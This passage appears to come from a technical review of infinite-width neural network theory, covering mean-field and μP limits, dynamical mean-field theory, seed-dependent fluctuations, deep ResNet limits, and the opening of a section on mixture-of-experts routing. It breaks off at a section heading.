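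F(ρ) = loss(ρ) + (λ/2) ∫ |θ|² ρ(θ) dθ + τ ∫ ρ(θ) log ρ(θ) dθ,

where λ is the strength of the pull and τ the noise level, or temperature. The last integral is minus the entropy.

This integral is strictly convex. For example, it is 0 for the uniform distributions on [0, 1] and [1, 2], but log ½, or about −0.69, for an equal mixture of the two, which is uniform on [0, 2] with density ½. If two different distributions both had the lowest free energy, their mixture would have lower free energy, which is impossible. So there is at most one minimizer.

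With the loss defined as half the squared error, the minimizer ρ* has the Gibbs form

ρ*(θ) ∝ exp(−[Ψ(θ; ρ*) + (λ/2)|θ|²] / τ).

Neurons are most common where the landscape is low, and they concentrate there more when there is less noise. Since Ψ depends on ρ*, the formula is an equation that must be solved for ρ*. This is easy for the linear neurons, because the Gibbs distribution is normal with mean (1 − m)/λ and variance τ/λ. Its mean must equal m, so m = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, the neurons end with mean 0.91 and variance 0.1, whether they all started at 0 or were spread out. The output is 0.91 instead of 1 because of the pull towards zero.

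*Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* proves convergence to the unique minimizer from almost any starting distribution when the neurons are smooth and have bounded output. The theorem doesn't require the neurons to have a scaling property or the starting distribution to cover directions in a special way, because the noise moves neurons into low-energy regions that contain none.

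Chizat (2022) proves in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* that the convergence is exponential if a log-Sobolev inequality holds. The inequality guarantees that the free energy falls at a rate at least proportional to how far it is above its minimum. *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022) independently proves the same result.

### The cost of noise

The noise keeps the neurons away from their best positions. Mei and colleagues show that this raises the loss by at most a constant times D times the noise level, so guaranteeing the same accuracy with more weights per neuron requires less noise.

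But convergence can become extremely slow when the noise is low. For logistic loss and neurons whose contribution never exceeds K in magnitude, Chizat's guaranteed rate is 2λ · e^(−2K/τ). With K = 1, lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the guaranteed convergence time by e¹⁸, about 66 million. This is a worst case, in which neurons must climb out of deep valleys by chance. The linear example has no such valleys, and its convergence time does not depend on τ.

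To keep the excess loss fixed as D grows, the noise must shrink in proportion to 1/D, and the guaranteed time then grows exponentially with D. Mei and colleagues also expect exponential growth in general, although they say one can construct examples where the time stays constant. Their theorem for finite networks requires a width that grows exponentially with the training time, so the required width can be doubly exponential in D.

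The later paper *Uniform-in-N log-Sobolev inequality for the mean-field Langevin dynamics with convex energy* (2024) proves a log-Sobolev inequality whose constant does not get worse as the number of neurons grows. It also covers certain ReLU networks, which Chizat's analysis does not.

Another option is annealing, which lowers the noise gradually. Chizat proves that the loss then approaches its true minimum if τ falls slowly enough, in proportion to 1/log t. He notes that Holley and colleagues showed in 1989 that a faster decrease prevents convergence in the simpler case where the neurons do not influence one another. Chizat's bound on the gap between the loss and its minimum is a constant times (log log t)/(log t). That ratio is 0.23 at t = 22,000 and does not fall to 0.046 until t is about 10⁴³.

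Annealing can work much better in practice than the theorem guarantees. Chizat tested it on a related problem, in which 50 particles had to match the positions of 10 points on a two-dimensional surface. The noise fell in proportion to 1/t, faster than the theorem allows, and stopped after 800 steps. Averaged over ten runs, the particles reached a consistently lower loss with noise than without it, because without noise they got stuck in worse positions.

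These results do not apply to ordinary SGD because they require independent noise for each neuron, and the noise in SGD comes from a random batch shared by all neurons.

### Which kind of uniqueness each theorem gives

The table applies the four meanings of uniqueness to the three main results, under the conditions given above. "Fixed time" means the training time stays the same while the width grows.

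| Result | Deterministic trajectory | Unique minimizer | Lowest loss | Agreement on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport equation (Mei and colleagues) | Yes, up to a fixed time | No | No | Up to a fixed time, from the same starting distribution |
| Global optimality (Chizat and Bach) | Yes, up to a fixed time | No | Yes, if the distribution converges | After long training, for squared error on fresh examples from the same data distribution |
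| Noisy training (Chizat) | Yes, up to a fixed time | Yes, for the free energy | Only approximately, unless the noise and the pull towards zero both vanish | After long training at infinite width, from almost any starting distribution |

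## Deep networks that keep learning features at infinite width

The transport equation describes networks with one hidden layer. In a deeper network, each middle layer has an N × N matrix of weights between neurons, and a single distribution over neurons cannot represent these connections. Early calculations for deep networks produced only the kernel limit, but Simon and colleagues write that researchers now widely accept that infinitely wide networks can learn features. Whether they do depends on how the starting weights and learning rates change with N.

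### Kernel limits and feature-learning limits

*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) considers all parameterizations built from powers of the width N. Each layer uses the matrix N^(−a) · w, where the entries of w are trainable and start with standard deviation N^(−b). Each layer has its own a and b. The learning rate is s · N^(−c), where s does not depend on N. This family includes the default settings of common software, the NTK scaling and the mean-field scaling.

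Some of these scalings are useless because activations or outputs grow without bound as N increases, and others because the network's function does not change in any fixed number of steps. For the rest, Yang and Hu prove that the features in the last hidden layer change by about N^(−r), where a, b and c determine the exponent r. The network learns features at infinite width if r is zero, but if r is positive, the features freeze and the function follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel. Yang and Hu also show that no scaling in the family gives an intermediate limit, such as kernel training with small nonlinear corrections. The NTK scaling has r = ½, so its features change by about 0.01 at a width of 10,000.

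The proof assumes that the activation function is tanh or a smoothed ReLU. The dichotomy can fail in a linear network, which has no activation function. If only the first layer trains, the network's features change but its output still follows a fixed kernel.

Yang and Hu also prove that every feature-learning limit starts from the zero function and has deterministic outputs at every later step. These limits therefore lack the random starting function that makes predictions depend on the seed in the kernel limit, and they need no special initialization to remove it.

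In the kernel limit, pretraining doesn't help a network with a second task, because it leaves the network's random initial features unchanged. Yang and Hu tested this on Word2Vec, an early method that learns a list of numbers for each word. The kernel limit gave essentially random representations of American cities and states, while the feature-learning limit separated the two groups. The feature-learning limit also outperformed finite networks, which approached its performance as they grew wider. The 2026 review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* still divides infinite-width theory into these two regimes.

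### The μP rules and one training step

Under μP, the extension of the mean-field scaling to deep networks, every layer learns features. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, list its rules for plain gradient descent next to those of standard parameterization, here with the largest learning rate that Yang and Hu's theory allows:

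| Layer | Standard: starting variance | Standard: learning rate | μP: starting variance | μP: learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | s/N | 1 | s · N |
| Middle | 1/N | s/N | 1/N | s |
| Output | 1/N | s/N | 1/N² | s/N |

We can see what these rules do by following one gradient step in a network with two hidden layers and no activation function, which would change the sizes below only by constant factors. On the input x = 1, the first hidden layer has values u₁, …, u_N of size about 1. The second has values h = Wu, and the output is f = v₁h₁ + … + v_N h_N. The target output is 1, and s is 0.1.

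Under μP, each vᵢ is about 1/N. The output is a sum of N such terms with random signs, so it starts at about 1/√N and the error is close to 1. The step then changes the middle weight Wᵢⱼ by 0.1 · vᵢ · uⱼ, which is about 0.1/N and far smaller than the weight's starting size of 1/√N. But the changes all line up with u. Together they change hᵢ by

0.1 · vᵢ · (u₁² + … + u_N²) ≈ 0.1 · vᵢ · N,

which is about 0.1 at every width.

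Under the standard rules, vᵢ is about 1/√N and the learning rate is 0.1/N. With the same error, hᵢ changes by about 0.1/√N, which is 0.01 for 100 neurons and 0.001 for 10,000. The change in W still raises the output by 0.1 under both sets of rules. In the standard network, this increase comes from many tiny changes in the features adding up, as in the kernel limit.

The other two layers of the μP network also change by the right amount. The output's gradient with respect to each uⱼ is about 1/N, so with a learning rate of 0.1 · N, each uⱼ changes by about 0.1. Each output weight changes by about 0.1/N, and together these N changes raise the output by another 0.1.

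Yang and Hu prove that μP is the only stable scaling in their family that updates every layer as much as possible. If a scaling updates a layer by less than this maximum, that layer keeps its random starting weights in the limit.

### What the Tensor Programs theorem guarantees

Yang and Hu derive these limits with a technique called Tensor Programs. It treats a whole training run as one long calculation with three operations:

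- multiply a list of N numbers by a random starting matrix, or by its transpose;
- apply a function to such lists, neuron by neuron;
- average over the N neurons.

The theorem guarantees that every such average converges to a deterministic number with probability 1 as N grows, provided the list of operations stays fixed. The network's outputs and errors are averages of this kind, so they converge too. Training for a fixed number of steps on a fixed sequence of batches therefore leads to the same limiting function for every draw of the starting weights.

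The neurons in a layer behave like independent draws from one distribution, which can be computed step by step. The main complication is that gradient descent uses each middle matrix W to compute the output and its transpose Wᵀ to compute the gradients. After the first step, the layer before W therefore contains a vector of the form Wᵀz, where z comes from the gradient. Multiplying that vector by W produces new random noise plus a copy of z. If the backward pass used an independent random matrix instead of Wᵀ, the copy of z would vanish and the network would have a different infinite-width limit.

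The limit is easy to compute for a linear network with one hidden layer, one input and one output. Yang and Hu show that it behaves exactly like a network of two neurons with fixed starting weights. One neuron starts with input weight 0 and output weight 1, and the other with input weight 1 and output weight 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step on the input x = 1 with target 1 changes the function from 0 to 0.2x, whatever random weights the wide network started from.

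The same network shows why the theorem needs a fixed sequence of batches. Suppose there is a second example, x = 2, also with answer 1. A step on the first example followed by a step on the second gives the function 0.445x, while the reverse order gives 0.526x. Neither function depends on the draw of the starting weights. But if the seed also sets the data order, as it does in *PolyPythias*, two infinitely wide networks with different seeds can learn different functions.

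The number of steps must also stay fixed as N grows. Mei and colleagues' bound for one hidden layer shows how the error grows with training time, but Yang and Hu's theorem gives no such rate. Yang and Hu note that a quantitative version is possible and would allow longer training at larger widths. Their theorem needs only mild smoothness of the activation function and the loss. It also keeps the training steps discrete. Each step therefore determines the next, and the question of whether a limiting equation has more than one solution does not arise.

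A deterministic limit can still take a great deal of computation. For networks with polynomial activation functions, the formulas involve polynomials whose degree grows exponentially with the number of training steps, and most other activation functions have no closed formula. Yang and Hu could therefore check the limits of nonlinear networks for only a few steps. In those tests, the average loss over 100 seeds at widths of 1,024 and 4,096 agreed with the theory.

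### Dynamical mean-field theory

Physicists describe the same limit with dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), a method they first developed for magnetic materials with random interactions. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, applied it to deep networks. DMFT follows a small set of averages, called order parameters. For each hidden layer, the two main ones are

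Φ(x, x′; t, s) = (1/N) Σᵢ φᵢ(x, t) φᵢ(x′, s),

G(x, x′; t, s) = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ(x, t) gᵢ(x′, s).

Here s is a second training time, not the learning rate. φᵢ(x, t) is the output of neuron i on input x at time t, and gᵢ(x, t) is the sensitivity of the network's output to that neuron's input, rescaled so it does not shrink with N. The feature kernel Φ is large when the layer represents the two inputs similarly, and the gradient kernel G is large when the same neurons matter for both outputs.

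These kernels determine how the network learns, because the neural tangent kernel is a sum over layers of a feature kernel Φ times a gradient kernel G. In the one-hidden-layer formula, the first term is the feature kernel and the second is the gradient kernel times x·x′. In the kernel limit, Φ and G keep their starting values. Under μP they change during training, but at infinite width they change in the same way for every draw of the starting weights.

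To find Φ and G, Bordelon and Pehlevan average over the random starting weights. After this averaging, the neurons affect one another only through a few averages over the whole layer. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) explains that the N coupled neurons therefore become statistically equivalent to a single neuron that moves under random forces. The solution is a set of kernels that determines the statistics of those forces and is reproduced by averaging over the neuron's possible paths. The equations also contain response functions, which measure how strongly a small push on a neuron affects its later behaviour. These functions account for the use of both W and Wᵀ, which produced the copy of z in the Tensor Programs calculation.

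The derivation assumes that one set of kernels dominates the average when N is large, which is a standard step in physics but not a proof. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) calls DMFT a "physics-inspired heuristic" and contrasts it with the rigorous frameworks of mean-field theory and Tensor Programs. The lack of a proof matters little for dense networks of fixed depth because, according to *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (2026), DMFT and Tensor Programs describe the same μP limit. The Tensor Programs theorem therefore supports the DMFT result for any fixed number of discrete steps. A DMFT calculation needs a separate proof for architectures or limits that the theorem does not cover, such as infinite depth.

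### Where training ends

None of these results shows that training reaches a low loss. Two lines of work do, but both assume that training converges.

*A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks* (Nguyen and Pham, 2021) extends mean-field theory to deep networks by multiplying the sum in every layer after the first by 1/N. If the starting weights are independent, each neuron in a middle layer then receives an average over N independent terms, and by the law of large numbers this average is the same for every neuron. For common networks with at least four layers of weights and constant starting offsets, Nguyen and Pham prove that all the weights in a middle layer move by the same amount, so the layer effectively has a single trainable number. μP avoids this because its middle weights start √N times larger, so their random parts do not average out and each neuron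 receives a different input.

For networks with two or three layers of weights, Nguyen and Pham prove convergence to the lowest loss from independent starting weights. For deeper networks, Pham and Nguyen's *A Note on the Global Convergence of Multilayer Neural Networks* uses correlated starting weights. The neurons must begin with every possible combination of incoming and outgoing weights. As in the Chizat–Bach argument, training moves the weights continuously and cannot destroy this variety in finite time, so the last hidden layer can always represent any function. When the output weights stop changing, the error must have zero correlation with every feature in that layer, so no systematic error can remain at any input.

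Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for μP with ordinary independent starting weights. They prove that the features of the different training inputs remain linearly independent at every step, so no input's features are a weighted sum of the others'. Each step changes the output weights by a sum, over the training examples, of each example's error times its features. Because the features are linearly independent, this sum is zero only when every error is zero, so training that has stopped must fit every example.

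| | Pham and Nguyen | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Correlated across layers | Independent normal draws |
| Data | A fresh example at every step, with bounded inputs | A fixed set in which no two inputs are orthogonal and no input has equally large inner products with two others |
| Activation function | Bounded, with a bounded slope, such as tanh | Smooth, such as tanh, sigmoid or SiLU, but not ReLU |
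| Convergence (assumed) | The weights approach a limit as training time grows | The weights stop changing after a finite number of steps |
| Conclusion, for a convex loss | The lowest loss that any function can reach | Zero error on the training set |

The convergence assumptions are the weakest part of both results. Nguyen and Pham show that, for two- and three-layer networks, training cannot reach the lowest loss unless their assumption holds. Chen and colleagues' condition is stricter than it looks, because gradient descent usually approaches its end point without ever reaching it, and features that are independent at every finite step could still become dependent in the limit. With cross-entropy loss and one correct label per input, the error is never exactly zero, so training cannot stop in the theorem's sense.

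The two theorems also give different kinds of uniqueness. Pham and Nguyen's theorem concerns the whole data distribution, so with a strictly convex loss every run that meets the assumptions ends at the same function, as with one hidden layer. Chen and colleagues' theorem covers only the training examples, so agreement on new inputs comes from runs following the same deterministic trajectory, which requires the same scaling, learning rate and sequence of batches.

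### Standard parameterization with cross-entropy loss

*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) notes that most practitioners still use standard parameterization. If all layers share one learning rate, Yang and Hu's theory allows it to be at most about 1/N, which freezes the features. Networks with standard parameterization do learn features in practice, and the paper suggests that this is because they have finite width and train with larger steps than the theory permits.

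*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) shows that finite width is just part of the explanation, because the best learning rates in practice shrink only like 1/√N. In the example with two hidden layers, a learning rate of 0.1/√N moves each feature in the second layer by about 0.1 at every width, as under μP. But it also moves the output by about 0.1 · √N, which is ten times larger for 10,000 neurons than for 100.

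With squared error, such outputs ruin training because the error y − f grows with the output, making the next step larger still. In a classifier with cross-entropy loss, the outputs are logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The error signal is the difference between the right answer and the predicted probability. It always lies between −1 and 1, so the logits can grow without making the updates explode.

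Haas and colleagues prove this for deep networks of fixed depth, a fixed number of SGD steps and a learning rate proportional to N^(−α):

- If α is at least 1, training is stable, but feature learning vanishes in every layer.
- If α is at least ½ but less than 1, the logits diverge while the activations and gradients stay bounded. Haas and colleagues call this controlled divergence. At α = ½, the middle layers learn features at a rate that does not depend on N, but changes in the input layer's features shrink like 1/N.
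- If α is less than ½, the activations and gradients diverge too.

With squared error, training already diverges whenever α is less than 1.

In Haas and colleagues' experiments with SGD, the largest stable learning rates of deep networks closely matched these predictions, shrinking like 1/N with squared error and like 1/√N with cross-entropy. The gap between the older theory and practice was also larger in shallow networks that saw each example only once, where finite-width effects build up less. These results are good evidence that the loss function explains much of the puzzle. Haas and colleagues still recommend μP learning rates, because the frozen input layer and growing logits make training depend on width.

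The limit at α = ½ is well defined but depends on the seed. Under standard parameterization, the starting logits remain random at infinite width, as in the kernel limit, and the first update depends on them. Suppose that in a two-class problem, one seed gives the right class a starting logit of 1 relative to the other class, and another seed gives it −1. The two networks assign the right class probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, so their errors are 0.27 and 0.73, and the second network's first step is 2.7 times as large. This step changes the features by an amount that does not vanish with width, so the two networks learn different features even at infinite width and with identical data. Starting both networks with logits of zero removes this difference.

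## How seed-to-seed differences shrink with width and grow with time

Real networks have finite width, so their starting weights still affect what they learn. A run's finite-width fluctuation is the gap between its prediction and that of the infinite-width limit. At a fixed training time and for large N, the variance of this gap across random starting weights is about

V(t)/N,

where V(t) depends on the input and the training time t but not on the width. This 1/N law applies when the limit itself is deterministic, which means mean-field or μP scaling, or the kernel limit with a starting function of zero. The typical gap is the square root of the variance, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many neurons. The law doesn't restrict V(t), which can fall to zero as training continues or grow exponentially.

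### Calculating the variance

In *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023) calculate V(t) for deep networks with μP scaling. They start from the order parameters q of DMFT, which include the predictions and the feature and gradient kernels. At width N, the probability density of q is proportional to e^(N·S(q)), where S does not depend on N. For large N, almost all the probability lies near the q that maximizes S, which is the infinite-width solution. S is approximately quadratic near its maximum, so q is approximately normally distributed with variance proportional to 1/N.

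The shape of that parabola depends on how much each kernel would fluctuate if everything else were held fixed, and on how strongly the kernels and predictions influence one another. A fluctuation in one layer's kernel changes the next layer's kernel and the predictions, and the changed predictions then alter every later training step.

The simplest case is a network in the kernel limit with one training example and a starting function of zero. The kernel value K = K(x, x) stays constant during training, but at finite width it varies between seeds around a mean λ, with variance κ/N. The error at time t is y·e^(−Kt). A small change in K changes this error by −t·y·e^(−λt) times as much, so the variance of the error is about

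(κ/N) · y² t² e^(−2λt).

The variance is zero at the start because every run begins with the same error. It peaks at t = 1/λ, then falls toward zero as every run fits the example. If y, λ and κ are all 1 and N is 100, the standard deviation is 0.037 at the peak and 0.003 at t = 5. On a new input x*, variance remains after training because the final prediction is y·K(x*, x)/K(x, x), and this ratio differs between seeds.

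Bordelon and Pehlevan compared their formulas with ensembles of 1,000 one-hidden-layer tanh networks trained on one example. The squared deviations from the limit fell as 1/N for every quantity they tracked. Their derivation meets the standards of physics but is not a formal proof. The full calculation rarely fits in a computer's memory because it needs a matrix with about T⁴P⁴ entries for T training steps and P examples, which is 10¹² entries for 100 steps and 10 examples.

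### Feature learning makes the kernel less random

Bordelon and Pehlevan control the strength of feature learning with a number γ. They divide the output by γ and multiply the learning rate by γ², so a small γ gives lazy training. In the tanh networks, the variance at the new input levelled off at a lower value when γ was larger.

A linear network with one hidden layer and one training example shows how this can happen. With very small steps, Bordelon and Pehlevan's equations for the output f and the kernel K become

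rate of change of f = K · (y − f), rate of change of K = 4γ² f · (y − f).

It follows that K² − 4γ²f² stays constant during training. If f starts at 0 and ends at y = 1, the final kernel is √(K₀² + 4γ²), where K₀ is the starting kernel. K₀ is 2 at infinite width. If one seed starts 5% higher, at 2.1, its kernel stays 5% too large in lazy training, but the excess shrinks to 2.5% with γ = 1 and to 1% with γ = 2. Training adds the same amount, 4γ², to K² for every seed, so a larger γ makes the relative difference between seeds smaller.

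The benefit is less clear in deeper networks. Each layer's feature kernel adds its own fluctuations to those from earlier layers, while fluctuations in the gradient kernels accumulate in the opposite direction. In a linear network of depth 4, stronger feature learning could raise the peak variance of the training error, but it still lowered the final variance of the NTK relative to the square of its mean.

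Finite width also shifts the average output over seeds, so averaging many narrow networks does not reproduce a wide one. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained image classifiers of several widths, eight runs each, and averaged the outputs at each width. The averaged narrow networks still learned more slowly than the wide ones, and at large widths N the difference in speed was roughly proportional to 1/N.

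### Training can remove the leading fluctuation

In *Limiting fluctuation and trajectorial stability of multilayer neural networks* (2021), Pham and Nguyen prove a version of the 1/N law for their mean-field networks of any fixed depth. The gap at a fixed time, multiplied by √N, approaches a Gaussian process. They then study how V(t), averaged over the training distribution, changes as training continues.

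If the infinite-width network starts at a global optimum, the output of a finite network with N neurons drawn from the same distribution deviates from that optimum by about 1/√N. Gradient descent reduces this deviation as it would any other error, at rates given by the eigenvalues of the NTK. Training could not correct a component with eigenvalue zero, but Pham and Nguyen prove that the deviation has no such component. V(t) therefore never rises, and it approaches zero.

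The same happens when the infinite-width network reaches an optimum only through training, provided that it converges quickly enough. Roughly, its average error signal must shrink faster than 1/t³, which Pham and Nguyen assume but do not prove. In their experiment, three-layer networks with widths from 50 to 400 learned to separate 100 handwritten digits into two groups. The loss converged at around step 10,000, and most of the variance reduction came after that.

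If the training set is finite, the result covers only the training inputs, so it is compatible with the lasting variance that Bordelon and Pehlevan found on a new input. The result also assumes that width goes to infinity before training time does, and that the infinite-width network reaches an optimum.

### When the order of the limits matters

In the earlier toy model, an average u starts at about ±1/√N and changes at the rate u − u³. This model violates that last requirement because u stays at 0 at infinite width.

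While u is small, the u³ term is negligible and u grows as e^t. V(t) is therefore e^(2t). The 1/N law holds at every fixed time, but each extra unit of training time requires e² ≈ 7.4 times as many neurons to keep the seeds equally close. The sign of u becomes visible when e^t/√N reaches about 1, which happens at

t = ½ ln N.

This formula gives the earlier times of 4.6 for N = 10⁴ and 9.2 for N = 10⁸. By then the bell curve around 0 has begun to split into two peaks, which move to 1 and −1.

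If N goes to infinity first, the variance is 0 at every fixed time, so it is also 0 in the limit of long training. If the training time goes to infinity first, the variance is 1 at every width. A theorem about a fixed training time therefore gives a variance of 0, even though a finite network that trains for long enough has a variance close to 1.

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, prove limits with this structure. In one of their problems, SGD must find a hidden direction v in n dimensions. At every step it sees a new n × n matrix, which is the signal λvvᵀ plus random noise, and it adjusts a vector x so that xxᵀ resembles the matrix. Let m be the component of x along v, which starts at about 1/√n. With step size 1/n and with time measured as the number of steps divided by n, the limiting equation for this random start is

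rate of change of m = 4m(λ − 1 − m²).

For λ = 2 this is the toy model running four times as fast. As n grows, m stays at 0 up to any fixed time, so Ben Arous and colleagues study √n · m instead, which follows an equation with random noise from the data. This quantity keeps returning towards 0 if λ is below 1 and grows exponentially if λ is above 1. At λ = 2, the random start and the noise in the data contribute equally to its eventual size, so fixing the starting weights would not determine the outcome. Ben Arous and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that SGD reaches √(λ − 1) or −√(λ − 1) after roughly n log n steps.

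The sign doesn't affect the result in this problem, because x and −x give the same xxᵀ. In the paper's examples with small neural networks, which classify points from clouds with little noise, the random start affects how good the classifier is. With two clouds and two hidden neurons, half of all random starts lead first to a poor classifier. When the clouds are arranged so that no straight line can separate the classes, 29 out of 32 random starts do. These probabilities do not vanish as the input dimension grows. But the chance of reaching the best classifier approaches 1 as the number of hidden neurons grows, because a wider network is more likely to have a good start.

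Many problems have no such split, and for them the general error bound, with its factor e^(CT), can be far too loose. Suppose a neuron's alignment w with the right direction grows at the rate w³. Going from 0.1 to 1 takes a time of about 50, and in that time the distance between two trajectories that start close together grows by a factor of 1,000. With C = 1, the bound's factor would be e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The actual growth is much smaller because the neuron is sensitive to small changes only during the brief period when it moves fast.

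Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) turn this observation into a theorem in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*. For a class of targets that depend on one direction of a d-dimensional input, the training time and number of neurons required are both powers of d. Their general result requires the landscape around each correct neuron to be strongly convex, and the neurons' average sensitivity to a small change in any one neuron to be at most about 1/T, where T is the time needed to learn the target. The toy model violates the sensitivity condition because its sensitivity stays at 1 near u = 0.

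### Depth compared with width

Fluctuations also build up from layer to layer. Consider a linear network with L layers of width N, no connections that skip layers, and starting weights of variance 1/N. Each layer multiplies the squared length of the hidden vector by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/N. After L layers, the variance of the feature kernel Φ(x, x), relative to its squared mean, is

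(1 + 2/N)^L − 1 ≈ e^(2L/N) − 1.

For N = 1,000, the kernel's standard deviation is 14% of its mean after 10 layers, 47% after 100 and about 250% after 1,000. The fluctuations depend on the ratio of depth to width, so if both grow in proportion, the kernel remains random however large the network becomes. ReLU networks behave the same way, with 5 in place of 2.

Residual networks (ResNets) avoid this accumulation. Each block adds a small change to the hidden vector instead of replacing it. If every change is scaled by 1/√L, the same calculation for linear blocks gives a relative variance of about 4/N at any large depth.

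Individual neurons are still random under this scaling. Each one receives L random contributions of size 1/√L, which add up to a random walk of size about 1 through the layers. An average over N such neurons is nevertheless predictable, so the kernels and outputs agree between seeds. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* proves this kind of limit during training for blocks with one weight matrix, under certain nondegeneracy assumptions. Reusing each matrix W and its transpose complicates the infinite-width limit at fixed depth, but the total effect is negligible when the network is very deep.

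With a factor of 1/L instead, the random contributions before training mostly cancel and add up to only about 1/√L, while the changes made by training line up and have a total effect of about 1. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (Chizat, 2025) uses this to show that very deep ResNets behave like infinitely wide ones. Suppose each block has M hidden neurons and the hidden vector passed between blocks has D dimensions. Neighbouring blocks see almost the same hidden vector, so averaging over L blocks works like averaging over the neurons of one layer, with an effective width of LM. For fixed D and any fixed number of training steps, the network approaches a unique limit as L grows, even if M = 1, with an error of about 1/L + 1/√(LM).

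Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, let all three sizes grow. Up to constants, the error is at most

1/L + √(D/(LM)) + 1/√D.

For L = 100 and M = D = 10,000, the terms are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.01. The second term is the largest, and when M equals D only greater depth reduces it. If the network's shape is chosen to minimise the bound, the error scales as the number of parameters to the power −1/6, so halving it takes 64 times as many parameters. Experiments suggest a power of −1/5 for the error in the network's outputs, so halving that error would take 32 times as many.

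The theorem requires D/(LM) to approach zero. When Chaintron and colleagues kept this ratio fixed in experiments, they saw a different limit. They note that the ratio falls with model size in the Llama 3 language models, so the condition is realistic. The constants in the bound are a more serious restriction, because they grow faster than exponentially with the number of training steps and examples, making the bound uninformative for long runs.

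A second paper, *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (Chaintron, Chizat and Maass, 2026), shows that the limit is gradient descent on an infinitely large model. Its error bound does not grow with the number of training examples, and it replaces 1/√D with a term that depends on the data. If the data vary in only r directions, this term is about √(r/D), or 0.1 for 10 directions and D = 1,000. The paper also drops an earlier requirement that D be at most a constant multiple of M, using an argument that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced from a single prompt. The result still covers only a bounded number of training steps.

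### More data and predictable loss curves

Most infinite-width theorems keep the amount of data fixed while the network grows. In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) say this assumption leads to overly optimistic predictions of performance when the total amount of data is large compared with the model, as in research on scaling laws. For deep linear networks, they instead let the width, input dimension and number of examples grow in fixed proportions.

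Bordelon and Pehlevan calculate that in a linear network with one hidden layer of width N, trained on P unrelated examples, each prediction fluctuates with a variance of order 1/N, so the fluctuations add about P/N to the total squared error. With fresh examples at every step, the corresponding term is D/N, where D is now the input dimension. These terms do not vanish at large width if P and D grow in proportion to N.

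The loss can be predictable even then. Suppose P and N are both 10,000 and the P fluctuations are independent, each with variance 1/N. Their squares add up to about 1 in every run, and this total varies by only 1.4% between seeds. Two runs therefore have almost the same loss, but their predictions differ by an amount that does not shrink as P and N grow together.

Benning and Döring (2026), in *Gradient Span Algorithms Make Predictable Progress in High Dimension*, treat the loss as a random function of the weights, drawn from a Gaussian process with no preferred direction. They prove that as the number of weights grows, the loss after any fixed number of steps approaches a value that doesn't depend on the draw of this function or the direction of the starting point. The theorem covers gradient descent with or without momentum. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025),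 a longer treatment, adds that the lengths of the gradients and the angles between them also become predictable.

To illustrate the effect, Benning and Döring trained an image classifier with 2.3 million weights from ten random starts per training method, and the loss curves nearly coincided over 120 steps. They point out that a single run is then representative and need not be repeated with the same settings. This holds for the loss, but the theorem does not cover predictions on particular inputs. The assumption that no direction is special is also strong for a neural network, because its weights belong to distinct layers. It rules out losses that depend on only one direction, such as the one in the toy model.

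## Theory of mixture-of-experts networks at infinite width

A dense network sends every input through all its neurons. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) network splits some layers into subnetworks, called experts, and usually runs only a few of them on each input. Whether wide MoE networks still follow a deterministic path during training depends on how they select experts, because a tiny random difference can change which expert an input goes to.

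### Routers, experts and load balancing

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and carries a hidden vector h of N numbers for each token. An MoE layer has M experts, each usually a small network with one hidden layer of Nₑ neurons. A router gives expert i the score rᵢ = qᵢ·h, where qᵢ is a trainable vector. In the notation of Vankadara, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, the layer adds to h the sum

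(1/K) · Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(h), taken over the K selected experts.

Here Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows with the expert's score rᵢ. The weight can be the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−rᵢ)), which depends only on that score, or it can come from a softmax over all the experts' scores. Softmax weights add up to 1, so the layer then does not need the factor 1/K.

Soft routing uses all M experts for every token, while top-K routing saves most of the computation by using only the K experts with the highest scores. For each token in each layer, the language model Mixtral 8x7B uses 2 of 8 experts, and DeepSeek-R1 uses 8 of 256. The selection changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the router learns only through the weights gᵢ of the selected experts.

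An expert that receives more tokens improves faster, and the router may then send it still more. Designers counteract this with load balancing. One method adds a penalty for uneven loads to the training loss. In *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers*, Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) instead give each expert a bias bᵢ and select the experts with the highest gᵢ + bᵢ. After each step, bᵢ falls in proportion to the expert's share of tokens minus the target K/M. With 2 of 8 experts active, the target is 25%. If an expert receives 40% of the tokens and the biases' learning rate is 0.1, its bias falls by 0.015.

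### A fixed number of experts under soft routing

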